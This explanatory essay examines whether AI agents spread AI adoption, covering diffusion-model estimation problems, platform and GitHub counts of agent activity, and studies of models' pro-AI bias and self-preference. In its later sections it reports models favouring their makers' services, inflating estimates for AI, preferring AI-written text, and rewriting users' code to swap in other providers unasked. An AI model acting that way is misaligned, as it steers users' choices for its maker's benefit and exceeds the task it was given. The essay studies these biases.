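Even if the Bass model were exactly right, estimates from an unfinished curve would be unreliable. Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to twelve innovations as more data became available (*Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, 1997). On average, each time the observed number of adopters grew by 10%, the estimate of q fell by about 10%, while the estimates of p and market size rose by about 15% and 5%, respectively.

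They then simulated sales from a Bass model with known coefficients, and the estimates moved by similar amounts. In simulations that resembled real marketing data, the standard method (nonlinear least squares) could underestimate p and the size of the market by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. This happens because the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether a small market is filling up through strong imitation or a large one through weaker imitation. The fitted ceiling is often close to the last figure observed, and q is overestimated to compensate.

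For a product with a true q of 0.38, a 30% overestimate gives 0.49. A modeller who expected the historical average might well attribute the extra 0.11 to agents. The bias is larger when the data are noisy, when data points are few, and when adoption is still far below its ceiling. All three conditions could easily apply to the Census Bureau's short series on AI use by American firms.

The appendix to Bemmaor and Lee's article shows how much estimates of q from real data can change as the series gets longer. For tetracycline, the estimate falls from 0.323 a month with ten months of data to 0.207 with all seventeen. For CT scanners, it falls from 0.622 to 0.367 as the series grows from 11 half-years to 18, while the estimated ceiling rises from about 30% of potential users to 41%. But for ultrasound machines, it rises from 0.504 to 0.621 when three more years of data are added. Bemmaor and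 Lee attribute the direction of the change to the shape of the true curve. The estimate falls as data accumulate if the curve is more skewed to the left than a Bass curve, and rises if it is more skewed to the right. A modeller can't apply a standard correction to an early estimate, because the full shape of the curve becomes clear only later.

A richer model may make the estimates less stable. In the 1997 study, Van den Bulte and Lilien looked at six innovations and found that estimates changed more in models with more free coefficients. The agent term would add another coefficient to a model whose three unknowns are already hard to estimate.

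### Friends who are alike

Some of these problems come from using market-wide totals. With records of who adopted, when, and whom they know, a researcher could check whether people adopt soon after their friends do. But friends tend to be similar, a pattern sociologists call homophily, and similar people often do similar things without influencing each other.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. Or both might like thrills, which led them to become friends through roller coasters and also to jump off the bridge. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump in the first case but not in the second. An observer who sees only the friendship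 and the two jumps can't tell which explanation is true.

In their proof, Joey's jump is evidence about his taste for thrills. Because people with similar tastes become friends, it's also evidence about Ian's taste, so it helps predict whether Ian will jump later even if Joey has no influence on him. Researchers can't estimate the size of any influence from the data unless they have measured the shared trait, or at least the part of it that affects friendship or behaviour. Otherwise, they need strong assumptions about how the variables are related, and even assuming that all the relationships are linear isn't enough.

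Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular check for influence. It rests on the idea that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas the effect of similarity alone should be equal in both directions. They simulated 400 people who each named one friend and whose behaviour depended only on a hidden trait of their own. Across 5,000 runs, the estimated effect of the friend's past behaviour averaged 0.026, although the true effect was zero. The apparent influence was stronger in the expected direction in about 77% of runs, so the check can give a positive result when there is no influence.

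For AI, the shared trait might be enthusiasm for new technology. Two founders meet at a software conference, and one starts paying for an AI note-taker in March and the other in May. Both might have subscribed even if they had never met, though the timing looks like imitation. The same enthusiasm could also lead both founders to use chatbots heavily, which would make it look as if AI systems had driven the subscriptions.

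A second simulation in the same paper shows how comparing groups with different levels of agent use can mislead anyone trying to estimate agents' influence. Shalizi and Thomas divided a network into two social types, with most friendships inside each type, and randomly assigned each person one of two options. People then repeatedly copied the choice of a randomly selected friend. Social type had no effect on anyone's choice, yet regressions showed a statistically significant association between type and choice, first in one direction and later in the other. If firms that use agents mostly watch other firms that use agents, ordinary copying could produce a link between agent use and AI adoption in the same way.

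### Replies from the modellers

Defenders of diffusion models accept much of this, but some argue that a curve's shape contains more information than a Bass fit extracts. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compares three ways that innovations spread. Under contagion, people adopt when they come into contact with adopters. Under social influence, they adopt when enough others have, and under social learning, they adopt when others' experience gives them enough evidence. Even when people differ, each process leaves a characteristic "footprint" on the curve, which Young describes as a restriction on how adoption can accelerate. Researchers can check this restriction against data.

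This could rule out some accounts of why AI is spreading. It would not distinguish agents from people when A = kF, because both then have the same equation and so the same footprint. It could help distinguish them if agents worked by a different process, for instance if people copied their competitors while agents waited for enough published reviews.

Another reply is to compare many curves, as Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004) did in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, using Bass estimates from 28 countries. They reasoned that if S-curves come from differences in what people can afford, the ratio q/p should be higher in countries with more unequal incomes. If the curves come from contagion, the ratio should vary with how much a country's culture encourages people to follow others, and it should be higher for products with competing technical standards,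 where buyers have reason to wait and see which one others choose. They found support for both explanations. No single curve could have shown this, because either explanation alone can reproduce any one curve.

Comparing q/p for AI products between places with more and less agent advice would need care, because places with many agents also differ from others in income, skills and industry. Most of their AI adoption curves are unfinished, so the estimates of q would carry the biases described in the 1997 study. Even if the comparison showed that a mechanism matters in general, it might not show how much the mechanism contributed in any one market.

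The most direct reply to the tetracycline reanalysis came from Van den Bulte himself, with two other colleagues. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) followed 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York for 17 months after the launch of a drug for a chronic viral infection. Unlike tetracycline, the drug was a risky choice, because the disease could be fatal and doctors could not quickly see whether the treatment was working. Each doctor named up to eight colleagues they discussed the disease with and up to eight they referred patients to. The manufacturer supplied the researchers with a monthly record of its sales calls to each doctor.

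Iyengar and colleagues controlled for those calls and, with a separate term for each month, for anything that affected all the doctors at once. The number of a doctor's contacts who had adopted made no significant difference, but the doctor's odds of adopting rose by roughly 10% when those contacts together wrote ten more prescriptions a month. Doctors who saw themselves as opinion leaders responded less to their contacts' prescribing.

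The evidence for contagion is moderate. Only one of the three measures tested was significant, and the doctors had chosen their own contacts, so some hidden similarity of the kind Shalizi and Thomas describe could remain. But the result held up under many changes to the model, and it makes sense that doctors facing an uncertain treatment would listen most to the colleagues with the most experience of it.

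This market's adoption curve had no pronounced S-shape, and the adoption rate did not trend upward. Someone looking only at the curve would probably have concluded that there was no contagion. Iyengar and colleagues point out that the company was making fewer and fewer sales calls to the doctors who had not yet adopted, which could have hidden a growing influence from other doctors. They could see this only because they knew which doctors the company had called on, and when.

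## The case for counting agents' actions directly

Iyengar and colleagues had the drug company's record of its sales calls, so they did not have to infer the calls from an adoption curve. Many software companies have similar records for AI agents, since they can often tell when an agent opens an account, creates a database or publishes a website on their service. A researcher with those records could count agent-initiated adoptions one at a time, even in a market where agents and imitation would produce the same curve.

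The records cover actions better than advice. They would miss the shop owner who subscribed to a writing assistant because a chatbot suggested it.

### How companies recognise agents

A coding agent works largely by running commands on a computer, as a developer would. Many agents set an environment variable, a named value that other programs can read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets one called CLAUDECODE. The documentation for Laravel's *agent detector*, a tool for web developers, lists the signs that identify 15 agents. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, publishes a similar tool that returns the agent's name.

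Agents that work through a company's servers leave other traces. A service that builds apps from customers' descriptions can create databases with an API key, a password that identifies one program to another. The database company can then attribute everything created with that key to the service. An agent can also connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving tools to language models. Under this protocol, the connecting program sends its name.

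Much of the evidence is public on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Developers save changes to a project as commits and propose them as pull requests. Some agents, such as Devin, submit work from their own bot accounts. Claude Code usually adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Projects may also contain a file of instructions for agents, called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular and active projects, collected 5,998 sets of these instructions, about one for every four projects.

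All of these methods identify the program that acted, but not who wanted the result. A database that Claude Code creates looks the same to the database company whether the agent picked the product or the developer asked for it by name.

### Databases and deployments

Three companies have published agents' share of the activity on their platforms. In Vercel's figures, a deployment is the publication of one version of a website or app.

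| Company | What it counts | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | New databases created by AI agents | 0.1% (October 2023) | 80% (October 2025) |
| Supabase | New databases launched by "some kind of AI tool" | Not given | Over 60% (June 2026) |
| Vercel | Deployments triggered by coding agents | Under 3% (about December 2025) | Over half (June 2026) |

The Neon figures come from *State of AI Agents* (2026), a report by Databricks, which owns Neon. Neon sells a version of Postgres, a widely used open-source database. Most of the rise happened before Databricks agreed to buy Neon in May 2025. Databricks already put agents' share at over 80% at that time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Databricks Agrees to Acquire Neon to Deliver Serverless Postgres for Developers*. In CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World's 'Best Postgres' Tech, CEOs Explain*, Databricks' chief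 executive described the same databases as "spun up by code, not humans". That definition is looser because it also includes databases created by ordinary scripts, such as one that sets up a test database every night.

Supabase sells databases and other ready-made parts for apps. Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* gives the June figure and adds that Paul Copplestone, the company's chief executive, said in August that exact AI attribution is hard to define. Later figures support his point. Sacra, an investment research site, put coding agents' share at roughly 70% in autumn 2026, but Knight's (2026) *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* put it at about 60% in December. Agents' share may have fallen, but the two figures more likely count different things.

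Vercel's series has the steepest rise. TechIntelPro's *Vercel Brings New Agent Framework and Full-Stack Capabilities to Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) reports the company's announcement that agents' share of deployments rose from under 3% to more than half in six months. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering the same announcement, gave the figure as more than half of all commits rather than deployments.

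An earlier Vercel post, *Agentic Infrastructure*, put the share at over 30% and said that weekly deployments had doubled in three months, with agents driving the growth. For every 100 deployments at the start of that period, there were 200 at the end, about 60 of them made by agents. Even if agents had made none of the first 100, the rest grew from 100 to about 140. Agents therefore account for at most roughly 60% of the growth, unless Vercel failed to detect some agent deployments.

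Vercel does not explain in the post how it detects agents. If it relies on its public tool, some of the rise could come from better detection, because Vercel added rules for recognising OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot in successive versions. The effect was probably small, because Claude Code made 75% of the agent deployments in the earlier post.

The three companies all sell to people who build software with agents, and a high agent share is good publicity. Still, the changes at Neon and Vercel are too large for loose definitions to explain, so agents do now start a great deal of software use. But the figures in the table don't show that agents spread AI, because Postgres databases and hosting accounts aren't AI products. They also don't show that agents choose their suppliers. The staff of an app-building service may have picked one database company for all its customers, which leaves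 the service's agent no choice.

### The twenty-fold difference

Vercel also compares the projects that coding agents deploy with those that people deploy, and reports that the agents' projects are 20 times as likely to use AI inference providers. These providers run language models, so a project that calls one has AI built into it, like the company website with the AI search box. Of the published figures, this is the most direct evidence of agents spreading AI.

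Vercel gives the ratio without the two percentages behind it. The share for people's projects can't be higher than 5%, since 20 times 5% is 100%. The two shares could be 1% and 20%, or 4% and 80%.

Agents might be adding AI to software whose owners did not ask for it, but people who use coding agents may also be more likely to want AI software. A founder who is building a chatbot probably codes with an agent, while a restaurant that changes its menu page once a year may not. The projects that agents deploy are also probably newer on average, because agents made few deployments before 2026, and new software is more likely to use AI no matter who writes it.

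Here are two invented cases, each with 1,000 projects deployed by people and 1,000 deployed by agents. In the first, agents add AI only when asked, but they get far more requests for AI software than people do. In the second, agents and people get the same requests, but agents often add AI without being asked.

| Case | What the owner asked for | People's projects that call a model | Agents' projects that call a model |
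|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | Software with AI | 20 of 20 | 400 of 400 |
| Different requests | Software, no mention of AI | 0 of 980 | 0 of 600 |
| Agents add AI | Software with AI | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agents add AI | Software, no mention of AI | 0 of 980 | 380 of 980 |

In both cases, 2% of people's projects and 40% of agents' projects call a model, so the ratio is 20. The cases differ only in projects whose owners did not mention AI in their requests, so the useful comparison is between agents' and people's projects in that group. Vercel could not easily make this comparison alone, because it hosts the finished projects, while the owners' requests are usually in the coding agents' logs.

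Owners who use agents might still be more willing to accept AI features they did not request. Comparing new projects by the same developer, some built with an agent and some by hand, would control for lasting differences between people. Randomly assigning the same requests to agents and human programmers would also control for differences between projects.

### Agents' marks on GitHub

Researchers can check claims about GitHub more easily than a company's private figures. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. In February 2026, 12.08% of the projects contained agents' files and another 11.51% had commits with an agent's mark, for a total of about 24%. The share with agents' files had been 7.89% at the end of October 2025, according to an earlier version of the study. These figures suit a diffusion model fairly well, because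 each project counts once no matter how much its agents do.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account, the kind of signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The total is a minimum because an unknown number of commits carry no mark.

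They also compared their commits with AIDev, another research team's dataset of pull requests by agents. The periods are not identical, but the two sources give almost opposite rankings:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex's work mostly reaches projects through squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one and erase the agent's mark. Claude Code mostly commits directly, so a researcher who counted only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects in which Khosravani and Mockus found its commits.

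The kind of work that agents appear to do depends on whether researchers examine pull requests or commits. New features make up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits, while fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

In the 315,426 projects with at least one AI-marked commit between December 2025 and April 2026, agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March, not counting commits by conventional bots. The share across all projects would be lower, because these figures exclude projects with no AI-marked commits.

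The main source for more recent months is *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) by Amplifying, which publishes a daily index of coding agents. In its December edition, 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests carried an agent's mark. By another of the company's measures, 30.1% of all October pull requests in 32 programming languages carried one. By both measures, agents now have a visible part in a substantial share of public code.

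The report's statements about growth are less reliable, because parts of the text are older than the numbers around them:

| Agent | The report's text on weekly pull requests | The latest week in its own table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Up about 20-fold in six months | 1.9 million, about 100 times the December 2025 figure |
| Codex | Flat, between 135,000 and 155,000 | 286,000 |
| Google's Jules | A "quiet riser", up 21-fold in nine months | 9 |
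| GitHub's Copilot agent | Halved since December | 170, down from 45,000 |

The updated numbers also have problems. An August snapshot of Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) shows 514,000 pull requests a week with Claude Code's mark, so the number almost quadrupled in three months. Yet Claude Code's share of sampled pull requests fell from 18% to 16.9%. For both to be right, the total number of public pull requests must also have roughly quadrupled since August. More likely, one of the measures changed. The company's *Methodology* page warns that its larger estimates can swing by 30% to 40% between runs, but that is too little to explain the gap.

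Jules and the Copilot agent each lost at least 99% of their marked pull requests within the same four weeks. Amplifying treats the Copilot agent's decline as real because it counts that agent's bot account exactly. But that count would also fall to zero if the agent switched accounts, and two unrelated products are unlikely to lose nearly all their users in the same month. Codex also briefly seemed to be absent from GitHub in November 2025, when the signal Amplifying relied on disappeared.

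Signals can also appear suddenly. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, marked almost none of its commits before February 2026 and about a million a month afterward. A Bass curve fitted to these counts would show a burst of adoption that didn't happen, as it would with the Census Bureau's change of question.

AgentPack, an academic dataset of 1.87 million code edits by agents between April and October 2025, is a sounder source for the period it covers. AgentPack checked the edits against copies of the projects' full histories instead of relying on search results, according to Amplifying. More than half of the edits came from Claude Code. But the dataset contains only agents' edits, so it can show how those edits divide among agents but not what share of all code agents write.

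All of these sources undercount agents' work because some of it is unmarked. Amplifying can find no public signal for 12 of the 34 agents it tracks, and Vaughan (2026) points out in *Agentic Very Much* that some agents let users turn their marks off. Public data also leave out companies' private code. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that agents open 48% of pull requests at the companies that have adopted AI most heavily. Those companies are not typical, but the figure suggests how much public counts could miss.

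Undercounting distorts the growth rate as well as the total, because the missing share changes over time, as Cursor's change of policy shows.

### Agents' work in AI projects

Amplifying also sorts agents' pull requests by industry. Its December report concludes that "AI is indeed building itself," with AI and machine learning accounting for 36% of the classified work and developer tools second at 12%.

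That conclusion needs a comparison with people, which the index doesn't provide. If 36% of human developers' pull requests also went to AI projects, agents would be no more likely than people to work on them. The index also takes an equal-sized sample from each agent, so Devin counts as much as Claude Code despite producing far less.

In October, Amplifying could assign only 21.1% of the sampled pull requests to an industry, and 38% of those went to AI projects (*Industries*, 2026). Only about 8% of the whole sample was therefore known to be AI work. The classification relies on the topics and descriptions that projects give on GitHub, and AI projects may be more likely than others to state their field.

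The share has fallen slightly, from 41.7% in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which covers late May to mid-June. This may be because the first people to use coding agents were more interested in AI than later users, which could also explain part of Vercel's 20-fold difference. But the change is small and may be due to sampling.

The amount of work in AI projects is a poor measure of AI's spread. When an agent fixes a bug in a machine-learning library, that counts as AI work even though nobody has adopted anything. When an agent adds a language model to an online shop's search box, that is a new use of AI, but the work counts as e-commerce. It would be more useful to look at projects that did not previously use AI, find the commit in which each first calls a language model, and record whether an agent wrote that commit.

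### Many actions, few adopters

In the Bass model, each adopter adopts once. An agent can create hundreds of databases for one customer, so its share of databases may be much larger than its share of adoptions.

Suppose a database company gains 100 customers in a month. Ninety-five of them create one database each by hand, and the other five each have agents that create 76. Agents created 380 of the 475 new databases, or 80%, the same share as at Neon, but they set up databases for only 5% of the new customers.

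Many of the databases may not last. Knight reports that Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice president of product and technology, said in an interview that agents launch disposable workloads and may abandon them. Copplestone (2026), in *Supabase is acquiring Turso*, writes that agents are creating millions of databases for prototypes, explorations, dashboards and apps, and describes a system that can give each agent its own. At more than a million new databases a week, Supabase would create over 50 million in a year, or about four for each of its 13 million registered users.

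Other figures suggest that the growth is not mainly waste. According to Sacra, the number of databases that Supabase manages grew from about 8 million to 50 million in a year, while registered users grew from about 3 million to 13 million. The average number of databases per user rose only from 2.7 to 3.8, so most of the growth came from having more users. Supabase's founders also report that nearly all sign-ups that come through agents become active, and that more of them go on to pay. The payments are better evidence of real adoption than the activity, because an agent that sets up a working database makes the account active whether or not anyone uses it afterward. Arkolith suggests also checking how many databases are still active after 7 or 30 days.

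Vercel's deployments have the same problem as the databases, because a project that publishes ten versions in a day counts ten times. The volume of AI use is no better as a measure of adoption. According to IT Brief, text passing through Vercel's service for connecting apps to language models rose in six months from about two trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month to 20 trillion. A few existing customers sending longer queries could produce much of that rise.

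A company could fix the units by counting each customer once, at the first database or deployment that stays in use. But many projects would have no period before they adopted an agent to compare the count with. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects adopting coding agents fell into two clusters. Some had existed for years, including one that added instructions for GitHub's Copilot after about 24 years. Others had used an agent from their first days, including 19 of the 28 projects they checked that use an agent called OpenHands. In an old project, researchers can see whether the code began to call language models only after the project adopted the agent. They can't make that comparison for projects that an agent helped to start, which are also the ones where an agent has the most influence over what goes into the software.

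## Whether AI systems favour AI when they advise and choose

Agents that only carry out people's wishes can speed up the spread of AI without steering anyone towards it. Suppose 1,000 office managers each ask an agent to get their weekly meetings written up. Without the agents, 300 would have picked an AI transcription service and 700 a human typist. Neutral agents would produce the same 300 AI adoptions, perhaps a little sooner because signing up takes less effort. If the agents favoured AI enough to switch one in ten of the other 700 managers to it, there would be 370 adoptions. Only the extra 70 require a separate agent term in the Bass model.

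Researchers do not need adoption data to test whether a model favours AI. They can ask it the same question thousands of times while changing one detail. They have found two relevant tendencies. Pro-AI bias, in which a model rates AI options more highly than the facts warrant, could increase the amount of AI in use. Self-preference, in which a model favours itself, its maker or its own output, mostly moves customers from one AI company to another.

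### AI in models' advice

The most direct evidence that AI systems favour AI comes from Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus's *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no web search and little or no step-by-step reasoning. They began with 20 questions about investments, fields of study, careers and startups, each in five wordings. A typical prompt was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?"

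AI appeared in 75% of the resulting lists, usually in first place, with an average rank of 1.23 when included. Nearly every list of startup ideas or fields of study included it, as did 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. The lowest figure for any one model was 57%.

These results show that AI is prominent in models' advice, but not that the advice is biased. Nobody knows how often AI should appear in a list of promising careers, and a well-informed human adviser in 2026 might also put it first. All the prompts asked for the best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work in which this wording made models recommend AI more often. To find bias, they needed questions with recorded answers.

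The researchers took 1,002 AI jobs from US government records of employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and matched them with 1,002 other jobs from the same records that had the same occupation code, state, industry, year and wage level. They then asked each model to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and left the location, industry and other details unchanged. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, but recorded salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. All 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than they did for other jobs.

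The swap proves that the title caused the higher estimates. It's weaker evidence that the estimates were wrong, because the records give the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation in an area, rather than the salary on offer. Employers must pay at least the prevailing wage. An AI engineer who earns 10% more than other engineers could have the same prevailing wage, so some of the apparent inflation may be a real premium that the records don't capture.

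The third experiment avoids this problem by using actual counts. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials American colleges had awarded in AI and in neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates for AI programmes were 28% higher than those for similar computing programmes. If a model correctly estimated 20 degrees for a computing programme, it would typically estimate about 26 for a matched AI programme that had also awarded 20.

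Each model received a programme's count from the previous year if one existed. Among programmes with a previous count, the overestimate for AI fell to 15%, so the models relied more on AI's reputation when they had less information. The confidence interval around the 28% is also wide, from 13% to 46%. When Trabelsi and colleagues analysed each of the three years separately, the difference was statistically significant only in 2024.

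Together, the experiments are good evidence that current models are somewhat too optimistic about AI. But none of them tested how a model answers when asked whether someone should start using an AI product. A chatbot that overestimates AI engineers' pay might also tell a shop owner to buy an AI writing assistant when a few email templates would do, but nobody has shown that models that make the first error tend to make the second.

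### People, algorithms and AI-written text

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) studied a choice more like the one between a typist and a transcription service. When they asked models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms, the models rated human experts higher. But when they showed models how well a person and an algorithm had performed and asked which should make the next prediction, the models tended to choose the algorithm, even when the person had done better.

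Asking a model whether it trusts AI is therefore a poor way to predict what it will choose. The main results come from models available in mid-2024, and smaller models were more likely to back the worse-performing algorithm, so agents that use larger and newer models may back it less often.

Models may also favour AI indirectly, by preferring text that AI wrote. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) took 109 products from a shopping website and had GPT-4 write a second description of each. They asked models to choose between two offers that differed only in the description. GPT-4 chose the offer with its own description 88% of the time, while human research assistants, who didn't know which was which, preferred GPT-4's version only 28% of the time. With summaries of scientific papers, GPT-4 chose its own version 77% of the time, but people also preferred that version 60% of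 the time, so GPT-4's summaries may simply have been better written.

The models in that experiment are old, and the human comparison was small. If the product result holds for current agents, their choices could also increase the use of AI. A seller whose customers shop through agents would have a reason to start using AI to write product descriptions, even if human customers preferred the old ones. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of this to a tax on taking part in the market. No agent would have recommended AI to the seller, so even complete chat logs would not show the cause.

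### Preference for a stated identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments on eight models for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. In the basic task, they gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to put their own names next to the pleasant words and a rival's next to the unpleasant ones. In tests through the companies' websites, between 87% and 98% of their answers fitted this pattern.

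When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, the interface that programmers use, its preference for itself disappeared. GPT-4o favoured itself in 51% of answers against Claude and 53% against Gemini, close to chance. On the website, hidden instructions begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The API has no such instructions, and without them GPT-4o sometimes answered that it was Claude.

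This allowed Lehr and colleagues to change a model's stated identity and nothing else. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of answers when told that it was ChatGPT, but in 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. The preference also moved to Kingo, a model they had made up. Telling GPT-4o that it was *not* ChatGPT didn't produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough to cause the effect. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased made little difference.

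Word lists are a long way from purchasing decisions, but the later experiments concern AI products. Lehr and colleagues posed as a software executive considering AI-based security software, and as a hospital representative considering a medical chatbot. They changed which company's model the product used and asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's average ratings were:

| Product | Identity in the instructions | Rating if the product used GPT | Rating if the product used Gemini |
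|---|---|---|---|
| Security software | ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Security software | Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot (safety) | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Medical chatbot (safety) | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In each row, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the product that matched its stated identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. When given its true identity, it never rated the Gemini product significantly higher in four comparisons, and once rated the Claude product higher, but when given a rival's identity, it favoured the rival's product all four times. The models significantly favoured the matching option in 20 of the 24 tests in this group, which also included ratings of job candidates who had praised one model or another.

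The differences are small, usually less than a quarter of a point. They mainly concern which AI product to choose, not whether to use one. But a hospital might ask about a single chatbot and buy it only if the rating is high enough. A slightly inflated rating could then lead the hospital to adopt a chatbot it would otherwise have rejected.

### Services that models put into code

A similar question arises when a model writes code that needs an outside service, such as file storage or speech recognition. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 17,014 prompts. The models' choices were highly concentrated. Nearly 79% of the programs they wrote for speech recognition used Google's service.

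The study began when one of its authors asked Gemini to fix code that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and Gemini rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. Zhang and colleagues then gave the seven models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2.0% of responses, the models replaced the service in the code with another provider's without being asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Replacements were most common in tasks that involved rewriting code and rare, at 0.3%, in tasks that only involved adding to it, so many may have been side effects of rewriting.

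This is not clear evidence of self-preference, because models from several companies favoured Google and Amazon. A Google model might choose a Google service only because it is the most popular one. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, dealt with this by comparing models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba with three models whose makers had no link to the services on offer. They then measured how much more often each company's model chose that company's services, or in OpenAI's case also those of Microsoft, its partner:

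| Model | Excess when writing single pieces of code | Excess when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 79% of the time when it built a ten-file project as an agent, and 43% of the time when it wrote the same ten files in one go without tools. If its first file used Google, later files for unrelated tasks such as translation also did about 90% of the time. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias.

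When writing single pieces of code, only six of the ten company models chose their own company's services significantly more often than the comparison models did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often until it worked as an agent. Catal and colleagues tested no Anthropic models. They also stress that they measured which services the models chose and not why, so a Google model might choose Google simply because it has seen more examples of Google code.

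These studies are good evidence that agents can influence which supplier a company uses. They provide little evidence about whether agents increase AI use, because every task already required an outside service, and many of those services, such as storage, are not AI.

### What coding agents install

The search box example depends on a more open choice, in which the agent can use a product or do without one. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested this kind of choice by giving Claude Code 2,430 requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new software projects. The requests covered 20 kinds of tool and never named a product. Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, the company behind the daily index of coding agents.

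Claude Code's most common choice was to build the tool from scratch, which it did in 252 of the 2,073 responses with a clear answer, or 12%. It usually wrote its own feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on for some users, instead of using a service that provides them. A manual check of 50 of the build-from-scratch responses confirmed about 80% of them, so the true share is probably nearer 10%.

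Claude Code still often chose existing products. Building was the top choice in only three of the 20 categories, and Claude Code picked Stripe for 91% of payment systems. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) covers 12 mostly different categories and puts the share of home-built tools at 28% for OpenAI's Codex and 33% for Claude Code.

Agents often write their own software, which they would not do so often if they simply pushed products. Some of this software replaces purchases. Firms in McKinsey's survey, for example, decided not to buy some software because they could make it themselves. But an agent that builds more also gives its user more code to maintain, possibly with the agent's help. A firm could therefore adopt fewer products while using the agent more.

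The second test also included requests for a search function. Claude Code most often chose the ordinary text search built into PostgreSQL databases (37%), followed by a home-built search (35%). Codex also chose these two most often, at 28% and 31% respectively. Most of the other choices were specialised search tools. Some of these offer AI features, and a home-built search could call a language model, so the results don't rule out that the agents added AI without being asked. But they don't suggest that agents usually use a language model where a keyword search would do. Neither test counted how often the finished code called a model, and that count would be needed to explain Vercel's 20-fold difference.

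The test did find large gaps on tools that the agents' makers own:

| Tool | Owner | Codex's choice | Claude Code's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig (feature flags) | OpenAI | 27% | 0% |
| Bun (runs JavaScript programs) | Anthropic | 13% | 63% |
| Cloudflare Workers (runs code on Cloudflare's network) | Neither | 49% | 9% |
| Twilio (text messages) | Neither | 25% | 59% |

The gaps for Statsig and Bun could reflect self-preference, but the gaps are also large for Cloudflare Workers and Twilio, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns. The Bun figures come from only 30 responses per agent. Amplifying itself describes the pattern as a correlation that training data or documentation could also produce.

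### Where the preferences come from

Ong argues in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that training data matters most in the agents' choice of tools. The published system prompts of Claude Code and Codex, the standing instructions from the companies that make them, recommend no particular tools. Preferences also differ between older and newer models. When choosing a JavaScript database tool for one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the older Prisma 79% of the time and the newer Drizzle 21%, while the later Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle. Newer models have seen more recent code, which could explain the change, but Drizzle may also be better. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data.

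The amount of training text about a product can differ from its market share. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30% but Microsoft's was only 2%, so the models' training data was not a representative sample of what businesses use.

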